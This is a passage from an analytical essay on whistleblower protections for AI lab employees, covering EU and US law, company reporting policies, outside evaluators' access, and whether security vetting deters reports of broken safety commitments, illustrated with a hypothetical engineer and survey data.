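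Brodie would probably have the most protection in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. If she worked in the company's Paris office and showed that she had reported a breach and suffered harm, a court would presume retaliation, and the company would have to prove that it had acted on duly justified grounds. The Directive lists dismissal, suspension and a transfer of duties among retaliatory measures. It does not mention removing system access, but its general definition covers any act that causes unjustified detriment because of a report.

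Under the Directive, a person who reports a breach is also not liable for acquiring the information unless acquiring it was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. The preamble applies this to employees who copy documents they were entitled to see, or who take them off the premises in breach of contract. Brodie could open the log file as part of her job, but a French court would still have to decide whether sending it home was necessary to reveal a breach, as the Directive requires.

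In Paris, she would have difficulty showing an infringement. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not prescribe the particular test that her company promised. The company might reply that it had run a different, adequate evaluation. But she would need only reasonable grounds to believe that her report was true and concerned a breach. She might also have to show that she had used the official reporting channel, depending on how her country had implemented the Directive.

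The federal bill would extend protection across the United States. Senator Charles Grassley and six other senators introduced it in 2025, with a companion bill in the House, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the bill would protect reports that a company had responded inadequately to a substantial and specific danger, even if it had broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board members made that kind of complaint, so the bill might have protected it. Under the bill, nobody could sign these rights away in a contract. In 2024 OpenAI had pressed departing employees to accept broad non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, and it dropped the terms after a public outcry.

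Neither the bill nor any of these laws protects employees for reporting a broken public promise alone. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) propose such protection in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. Without it, employees have to present the broken promise as some other violation. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's restrictive contracts, arguing in part that breaking public safety commitments misled investors. Wilson and colleagues observe that under this theory, a company that promised nothing could develop dangerous models and leave its staff unprotected.

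A statute can also work too slowly to help. Wilson and colleagues cite John Barnett, a Boeing employee who complained of retaliation under the aviation whistleblower law. The Labor Department's investigation took nearly four years, and he died three years later while still giving evidence. Wilson and colleagues want AI employees to be able to take their cases to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

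### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, gives staff several ways to report a problem, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. It also states that confidentiality agreements do not stop employees from reporting to government agencies. OpenAI says it does not prohibit reports to law enforcement, but Wilson and colleagues found it unclear whether this also means it will not punish employees for making them, and whether the statement covers reports to Congress.

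In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a designated officer. It promised protection from retaliation, a route to the board if the complaint concerned that officer, and that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. The policy fits Brodie's case better than most of the laws do, because it covers breaches of the company's own safety rules whether or not a statute makes those rules binding.

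Both companies forbid punishing people for making reports. Neither seems to have published rules for security investigations of someone who has recently made a report, as happened in Brodie's case. The head of safety could therefore cut her access on 9 March and still honestly say that the company does not tolerate retaliation.

### Keeping the security decision apart

The most useful rule would bar managers named in a complaint from deciding anything about the complainant's access or employment. Brodie had told the head of safety about a failure in her manager's department, so someone else should have decided whether she still needed the repository. One practical objection is that her manager knows best what her work requires, and investigators would have to ask him whether a download was normal. The investigators could take his evidence and still leave the decision to an executive from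 another department.

The more serious objection is that if a complaint triggers special treatment, an employee who intends to steal and expects to be caught has a reason to file one. This is a strong argument against any rule that freezes security action after a complaint. It is a much weaker argument against a second opinion, because security staff could still cut off a suspected thief within minutes and someone outside the dispute could review the case a day or two later.

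**Written reasons.** The objection to written reasons, as to California's investigative reports, is that a spy could learn from them how investigators caught him. But the company could tell Brodie which rule she broke, which file she sent and when, without revealing its methods. To explain the access cut, it could say what change in her work had made the repository unnecessary and whether colleagues in the same role had lost access too. She could use a false answer in court, which is one reason company lawyers might resist the rule.

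**Time limits.** Investigations vary in length, and the FBI may ask a company to wait to avoid alerting a suspect. A 30-day limit that someone outside the security team can extend would allow for that. Each extension would leave a record of who asked for more time and why.

**Continued pay** faces the weakest security objection, since a salary gives nobody access to a system. If Brodie earned $400,000 a year, 60 days of pay would cost about $66,000. A company may dislike paying someone who turns out to be a thief, but a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford it. Continued pay would also remove the pressure to resign that worried Horowitz in the FBI's case.

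**Outside review.** An outside lawyer could review Brodie's file, or the files of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Any extra reader might leak, but the company could limit that risk by having the reviewer work in its offices, on its machines. Making the reviewer independent would be harder, because the company would choose and pay the person. Under the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), testers should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. The same standard would suit reviewers.

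**Preserved evidence.** Brodie sent the log home because she did not trust the company to keep it. If the company had let her put a copy in a store that neither she nor her managers could alter, she would have had no good reason to break the rule. An employee who had that option and still emailed the file home would look much more suspicious. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published safety documents, but it sets no such requirement for test logs. A store of files about safety failures would be an attractive target for thieves, so the company could instead lock the file where it already is, which would create no new copy.

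I would put preservation and an independent decision-maker first, because they deal with problems that arise in the first few days.

 Pay and time limits matter more as the weeks go by.

### Talking to outside evaluators

Brodie might also have told an outside evaluator about the skipped test. SB 53 would not protect that conversation, so she would depend on her company's rules about whom she may talk to. OpenAI and Anthropic each set terms for evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and the two sets of terms would treat her differently.

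Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

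Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If Brodie worked there, she could tell METR about the crashed test and show its staff the log on a company machine, without using a private messaging app or her own email. The exceptions could still limit what METR learns. If the test had failed because of something in the model's architecture, she could not explain the cause. If company lawyers ran the inquiry into her conduct, its file might be privileged, and METR could not read it to see whether the company had punished her for the report.

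The security argument for such limits is that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, also from Reuters, reports that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Barring work at two labs seems reasonable, but having employees watch would make it very hard for anyone on staff to report a problem in confidence. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Evaluators can also reduce the security risk themselves. METR (2026) says it commissions security testing and audits at least once a year and escalates alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours.

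OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, as thezvi reports. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is fair in that an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a published claim is hard to withdraw. But if Brodie told Apollo that the test had crashed, Apollo would need the company's confirmation or the log to publish that. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and the assessors have no access to its Slack, so they might never find the log unless an employee pointed them to it.

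## Does tighter vetting deter reports of broken safety commitments?

Tighter vetting and access control at AI labs probably deter some employees from reporting broken safety commitments, but nobody seems to have measured how many. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from surveys of American civil servants, studies of how people behave when they think the government is watching, and former OpenAI researchers' accounts of colleagues who stayed. There are also good reasons to think that vetting adds little to the existing pressures not to report.

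### The argument

The case for a deterrent effect has four premises:

1. Vetting, monitoring and access rules give managers more grounds for dismissing someone.
2. The employee can rarely contest those grounds.
3. Colleagues see a critic lose her job on security grounds and suspect that the criticism was the real reason.
4. Some of them then keep quiet about problems they find.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic. If an engineer has a 3 percent chance each year (an invented figure) of accidentally breaking any given security rule, her chance of breaking at least one in a year is about 26 percent with ten rules and about 70 percent with forty. Monitoring matters as much as the rules, because a manager cannot use a breach that nobody recorded.

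The second premise is well supported. Courts generally will not review the merits of a clearance decision, and a lab usually does not have to offer its staff an appeal.

The last two premises are about what colleagues believe, so a company could enforce every rule honestly and still deter people from speaking up. Colleagues seldom know the facts of a case and have to guess. A dismissal under a pretext, however, would deter nobody if no one connected it with dissent.

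### Logs, lost files and fewer witnesses

Access controls could also suppress reports without anyone losing a job. Suppose Hanna Brodie, the imaginary engineer who discovered a crashed safety test, had used her company's anonymous channel. The company's records would show who had opened the test's log file that week. If only three people had, the anonymous channel would give her very little protection.

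For *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked the offices of federal inspectors general how to protect a source. One answered that wrongdoers often use circumstantial evidence to work out who complained. Another suggested that the employee fill the report with details that several people know and list herself among the possible witnesses, so that she later appears to have answered questions rather than started the inquiry. This would fail if detailed access logs showed that she was the only witness who had opened the file. A third advised against anonymity when only a handful of people know the facts, because a named source can at least prove later that managers knew about her report.

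An employee who loses access also loses the evidence needed to support a report. Barlow, the Pentagon analyst, could not return to the reading room to show when he had read the documents. An employee who expects the same treatment has to copy files before she complains, and the copying may itself be a breach.

Need-to-know rules also reduce the number of people who could report a broken commitment. Suppose each person who knows about a skipped test has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 88 percent. If the company limits the project to three people, the chance drops to 27 percent, even though each person is as willing to report as before. In practice colleagues share the same fears, so the 88 percent figure is probably too high, but a report is still clearly less likely when fewer people know.

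### A simple model of the decision

In a simple model, an employee reports a problem when

q × V > p × L

Here q is the chance that her report gets the problem fixed, and V is how much she would give up to see it fixed, whether out of conscience, fear of an accident or pride in her work. Reporting raises her chance of dismissal by p, and L is what she would lose if dismissed. The smallest V that makes reporting worthwhile is p × L / q.

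The numbers in this table are invented, including the $2 million she would lose if dismissed, mostly in shares she has not yet received. Real losses can also be large. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI staff could forfeit lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

| Situation | p | q | V needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new controls | 5% | 40% | $250,000 |
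| Only the risk of dismissal rises | 15% | 40% | $750,000 |
| Only the chance of success falls | 5% | 25% | $400,000 |
| Both change | 15% | 25% | $1.2 million |

The effects of the two changes multiply, so together they raise the threshold almost fivefold, from $250,000 to $1.2 million. But they deter only people whose V lies between those amounts. Under either regime, someone convinced that a skipped test could lead to mass deaths would report it, and someone who regarded the test as paperwork would not.

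This matters for safety commitments because breaking one often looks like a minor procedural lapse at the time. Brodie knew that a test had crashed but didn't know what it would have found. If the model is roughly right, tighter controls mainly suppress modest, early reports of this kind and have less effect on warnings of an obvious catastrophe.

The cost of dismissal matters as much as its likelihood. If a rival lab would hire Brodie within a week and replace most of her shares, L might be only $500,000. Even with both changes in the table, she would need a V of only $300,000. A strong job market for AI researchers could therefore cancel most of the deterrent effect, unless the accusation of mishandling secrets hurt her chances with other employers.

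The model leaves out loyalty to colleagues, guilt about staying silent and the hope that someone else will speak first. It also treats p and q as known, but Brodie would have to estimate both from what had happened to other people, so one conspicuous dismissal could matter more than a change in the written rules.

### What federal employees say about silence

The Merit Systems Protection Board has surveyed the federal workforce about whistleblowing since the early 1980s. In 2010, 42,020 people answered, 58 percent of those it asked. The board asked them to imagine observing a danger, fraud or other wrongdoing the next day, and to say what would affect their decision to report it. These are some of the concerns that people said would matter to some or a great extent:

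| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Whether they had sufficient proof | 74% |
| That it might not be serious enough | 58% |
| That nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| That it would damage relations with co-workers | 41% |
| That they would be suspended, demoted or dismissed | 37% |

Answers from people who actually kept quiet are better evidence than answers from people imagining the choice. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) reports on a 1992 survey with 13,432 respondents, 18 percent of whom had seen something illegal or wasteful in the previous year. Among those who had not reported it, 59 percent thought nothing would be done, 33 percent feared retaliation and 20 percent feared being identified (they could choose more than one reason). According to GAO, an earlier survey found that 69 percent of employees who knew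 of misconduct in 1983 did not report it. The main reason, which 53 percent gave, was again that they thought nothing would be done.

In the terms of the model, these employees worried more about q than about p. This counts against the argument from fear of dismissal alone, but less against the full argument, because controls that deprive a reporter of documents also lower q. Three-quarters of the people who imagined making a report in the 2010 survey would have worried about their evidence, but only 15 percent of those in the 1992 survey who had kept quiet gave a lack of evidence as a reason. Losing access to files may therefore deter fewer people than the 2010 figure suggests.

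Employees were much more likely to report serious problems. In 1992, 78 percent of those who had seen a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35 percent of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit. The 78 percent figure is imprecise because that group probably contained only about 110 people. The gap fits the model's prediction that people with a high V report anyway.

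The survey results over time also weaken the case that retaliation simply silences employees. Among employees who made reports, the share who said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal rose from 24 to 37 percent between 1983 and 1992, while the share of observers who told someone able to act rose from 30 to 50 percent. Congress strengthened whistleblower protection in 1989, which may have encouraged people to report despite the risk. More reports may also have provoked more reprisals.

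The surveys cannot show how likely people who report wrongdoing are to lose their jobs, because the board surveys only current government employees. A few respondents in 2010 said they had been dismissed in reprisal. The board found this odd and could only suppose that they had been reinstated or had found other government jobs. Most of the civil servants surveyed also had more legal protection against dismissal than a typical AI engineer has. The 1992 sample left out the FBI, where every employee needs a clearance. The board was studying whistleblowing in general rather than the effect of security vetting.

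The third premise, that colleagues notice and react, has some support from later work by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board. Its *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) covers retaliation, discrimination, nepotism and other conduct that the law forbids in federal personnel decisions. The board classed 64 percent of employees who had neither seen nor experienced any of these as engaged with their work, compared with 33 percent of those who had only seen them happen to others and 16 percent of those who had experienced them. This is a correlation, since unhappy employees may be quicker to see misconduct, and it measures morale rather than willingness to report. Still, it suggests that seeing others mistreated can hurt employees' morale.

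The board went further, stating that employees are less likely to disclose wrongdoing if they believe they have seen others suffer for doing so (quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*). This is almost exactly the fourth premise, but it seems to be the board's judgement about human behaviour rather than something its surveys measured.

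Perceptions of retaliation can change quickly. The share of federal employees who said they had seen or suffered retaliation for whistleblowing was 8.1 percent in 2010, 14.3 percent in 2016 and 6.5 percent in 2021. The changes may partly reflect who answered and what they could see. Response rates fell from 58 to 39 and then 33 percent, and the 2021 survey took place during the pandemic, when many people worked from home and saw less of their colleagues.

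### Surveillance and self-censorship

Other research concerns monitoring rather than punishment. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the public learned in June 2013 how widely the National Security Agency monitored the internet, even though nobody had been punished for reading such articles.

The same year, Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, published an experiment that reminded some participants that the government could monitor what they did online. She then asked participants whether they would comment on a post about American air strikes. The reminder tended to make people less willing to express an opinion they thought unpopular, particularly if they regarded the surveillance as justified. If the same holds at AI labs, staff who accept that spies are a real threat might censor themselves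 most.

These findings apply only loosely to employees. Reading an article or commenting on a post matters little to most people, so slight unease is enough to stop them, whereas an employee who has found a skipped safety test has a stronger reason to act. Both studies also concern a government watching strangers, while an employee already knows that her employer keeps logs and may have stopped thinking about them. The research supports the claim that monitoring can change behaviour without punishment, but it gives very little indication of how large the change would be in a workplace.

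### Reports of fear inside AI labs

The most direct claims come from the three researchers OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal, in the story carried by Hindustan Times, that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. In their letter, the three blamed both the dismissals and the internal and external communications about them. According to Engadget, they wrote that colleagues feared working in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Engadget also quotes Wang's warning to remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why".

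OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" in the statement quoted by NDTV.

The researchers have an interest in showing that the company harmed its own culture, and their account is secondhand. No current employee seems to have confirmed it publicly under their own name. That is almost no evidence either way, since an employee too frightened to raise a safety concern would be unlikely to give an interview about that fear. The accounts came within days of the dismissals, when anxiety would be highest, and do not show whether anyone withheld a particular report.

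Fear of retaliation at OpenAI also predates the latest security measures. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, that several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The group's complaint then was about secrecy and restrictive exit agreements. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov two months before, which may have added to the fear. But most of its recent hiring of insider-risk staff came later, so vetting cannot be the original cause.

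Staff at Google DeepMind have described a similar fear. *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian news site's account of a Washington Post report, describes employees who felt intimidated by a non-disparagement clause that many had signed when they joined. One thought the clause might be unenforceable but was meant to scare people. This supports the idea that a rule can silence people even if nobody enforces it, although this rule was a contract term rather than an access control. Dozens of employees also joined a discussion group about the clause, and some openly criticised it there, so it did not intimidate everyone.

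Lack of information may deter reports as much as fear does. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign statement, interviews with current and former staff show that many do not know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting systems. People who agree to talk to campaigners are probably more critical than their colleagues, so we cannot use the interviews to estimate how common this is among staff.

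A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, may eventually provide that figure. AIWI has invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI to complete an anonymous questionnaire that covers barriers to speaking up. It developed the questions with Coventry University and plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared. The instructions advise staff to use a personal device and a private network, but the people most afraid of monitoring may still be the least likely to answer, which would make the results too reassuring.

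Transformer reports that one AI company sent a group a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

### Why vetting may add little

Private employers in the United States can already fire most employees without a reason. A manager who wants to fire a critic does not need a Signal message or a misdirected email as grounds, so a few more security rules might barely change p. This objection is strong for policy critics, whom the law mostly does not protect. OpenAI could have fired a researcher for arguing against a model design as easily in 2022 as in 2026.

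When an employee has made a protected disclosure, California's AI law requires the company to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. A recorded security breach gives the company evidence for that claim. The new controls may therefore add most to the employer's power in the cases where the law was meant to restrain it.

The reason a company gives for a dismissal also matters outside court. In the podcast transcript *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys" and leave. If he is right, dismissing a critic without giving a reason would risk losing staff even where it is legal. Saying that the critic mishandled sensitive information would reduce that risk, because colleagues who dislike spies and leakers might accept it. But the more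 colleagues believe that explanation, the less the dismissal would deter them from raising concerns themselves.

### Staff who want more security

Many warnings from inside AI labs have been about weak security. Aschenbrenner's memo asked OpenAI to protect its secrets better. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that the two employees who had warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach were not alone, and that others asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used for daily safety management. These employees were asking for stricter controls, and a company that adopts such controls shows that internal warnings can succeed.

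That raises q for the next person with a security concern. It may not necessarily raise q for someone who reports that the company skipped a test to meet a release date, because fixing that problem slows the company down in a different way. Asking for tighter security also doesn't protect a person from security measures. Aschenbrenner lost his job after a leak investigation, whatever the true reason for his dismissal.

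The evidence on whether OpenAI heeds employees' warnings is mixed. Employees in Frenkel and colleagues' story said the company added no security protocols after the two warnings about monitoring. But the same story reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. A spokesman said the company took reports seriously and had internal channels for them. An employee deciding whether to speak in October 2026 could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was more likely to act on warnings than it had been in the spring, at least after a public disaster.

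### Clear rules as protection

Access rules can also make reporting safer. If a company tells staff which outsiders they may talk to, on which system and about what, an employee who follows the rules has a good defense against an accusation of leaking. Anthropic does some of this in its arrangement with the evaluator METR, telling staff to share most information and naming the exceptions. In the model, if a clear rule cut p from 5 to 2 percent and left q at 40 percent, the threshold for reporting would fall from $250,000 to $100,000.

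Logs can help the employee too. A log could show that Brodie opened the crashed test as part of her normal work and that nobody had run it again.

The federal surveys offer some support. In 2010, 74 percent of employees who said their agency had taught them their whistleblower rights thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14 percent of those who said it had not. People who trust their agency may answer both questions favourably, so training may not explain the whole gap. Rules would also have to state what staff may do, because a longer list of prohibitions would give an employee more ways to break one and no safe way to report. The benefit depends on the employer obeying the rules too, because an employee who cannot see the logs cannot use them in her defence.

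### Staff who spoke up anyway

Staff at major AI developers organised openly in 2026, so fear probably did not dominate the labs. Hindustan Times reports that they signed a letter over the summer. This was apparently the petition on pacing AI that Wang signed with more than a thousand others.

In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, employees at several labs discussed how to press for more caution. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen employees, reports that some urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. An Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what staff were already saying. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic both had many more counter-intelligence staff than two years before, but this increase in monitoring had not prevented open disagreement.

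This is good evidence that the labs tolerated a great deal of policy criticism, but weaker evidence about reports of broken commitments. Someone who signs the letter reveals no secret, accuses no manager, and shares the risk with more than a thousand others, much as Los Alamos staff did when they petitioned for Oppenheimer in 1954. Brodie, by contrast, would have to say that a particular test had not run, and her manager would know that she was one of the few people who could have known. Staff also signed the letter and approached executives before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so these actions don't show how willing staff have been to speak since.

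Some of the organising also took place in encrypted chats and at private dinners, which people choose for many reasons, including ordinary privacy. But OpenAI has since cited the use of Signal among its reasons for dismissing researchers, so an employee who joined those chats in September might hesitate to join them now.

### How a lab could find out

The companies could measure the effect better than outsiders can, most simply by comparing the number of reports made through internal channels before and after a change in security policy. According to the campaign statement on whistleblowing policies, none of the major AI companies published such outcome data. A count would also be ambiguous, because a fall might mean that staff were afraid to report or that the company was breaking fewer commitments.

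The Merit Systems Protection Board avoids that problem by asking people first whether they have seen wrongdoing in the past year, and then whether they reported it. A lab could ask the same two questions about safety commitments, once before new controls and again a year after. If 60 of 1,000 employees had seen a broken commitment each time, but the number who reported it fell from 40 to 20, the controls would be a plausible cause. The lab would still have to rule out other changes that year, such as a well-known dismissal. It would also have to persuade its staff that nobody could trace their answers.
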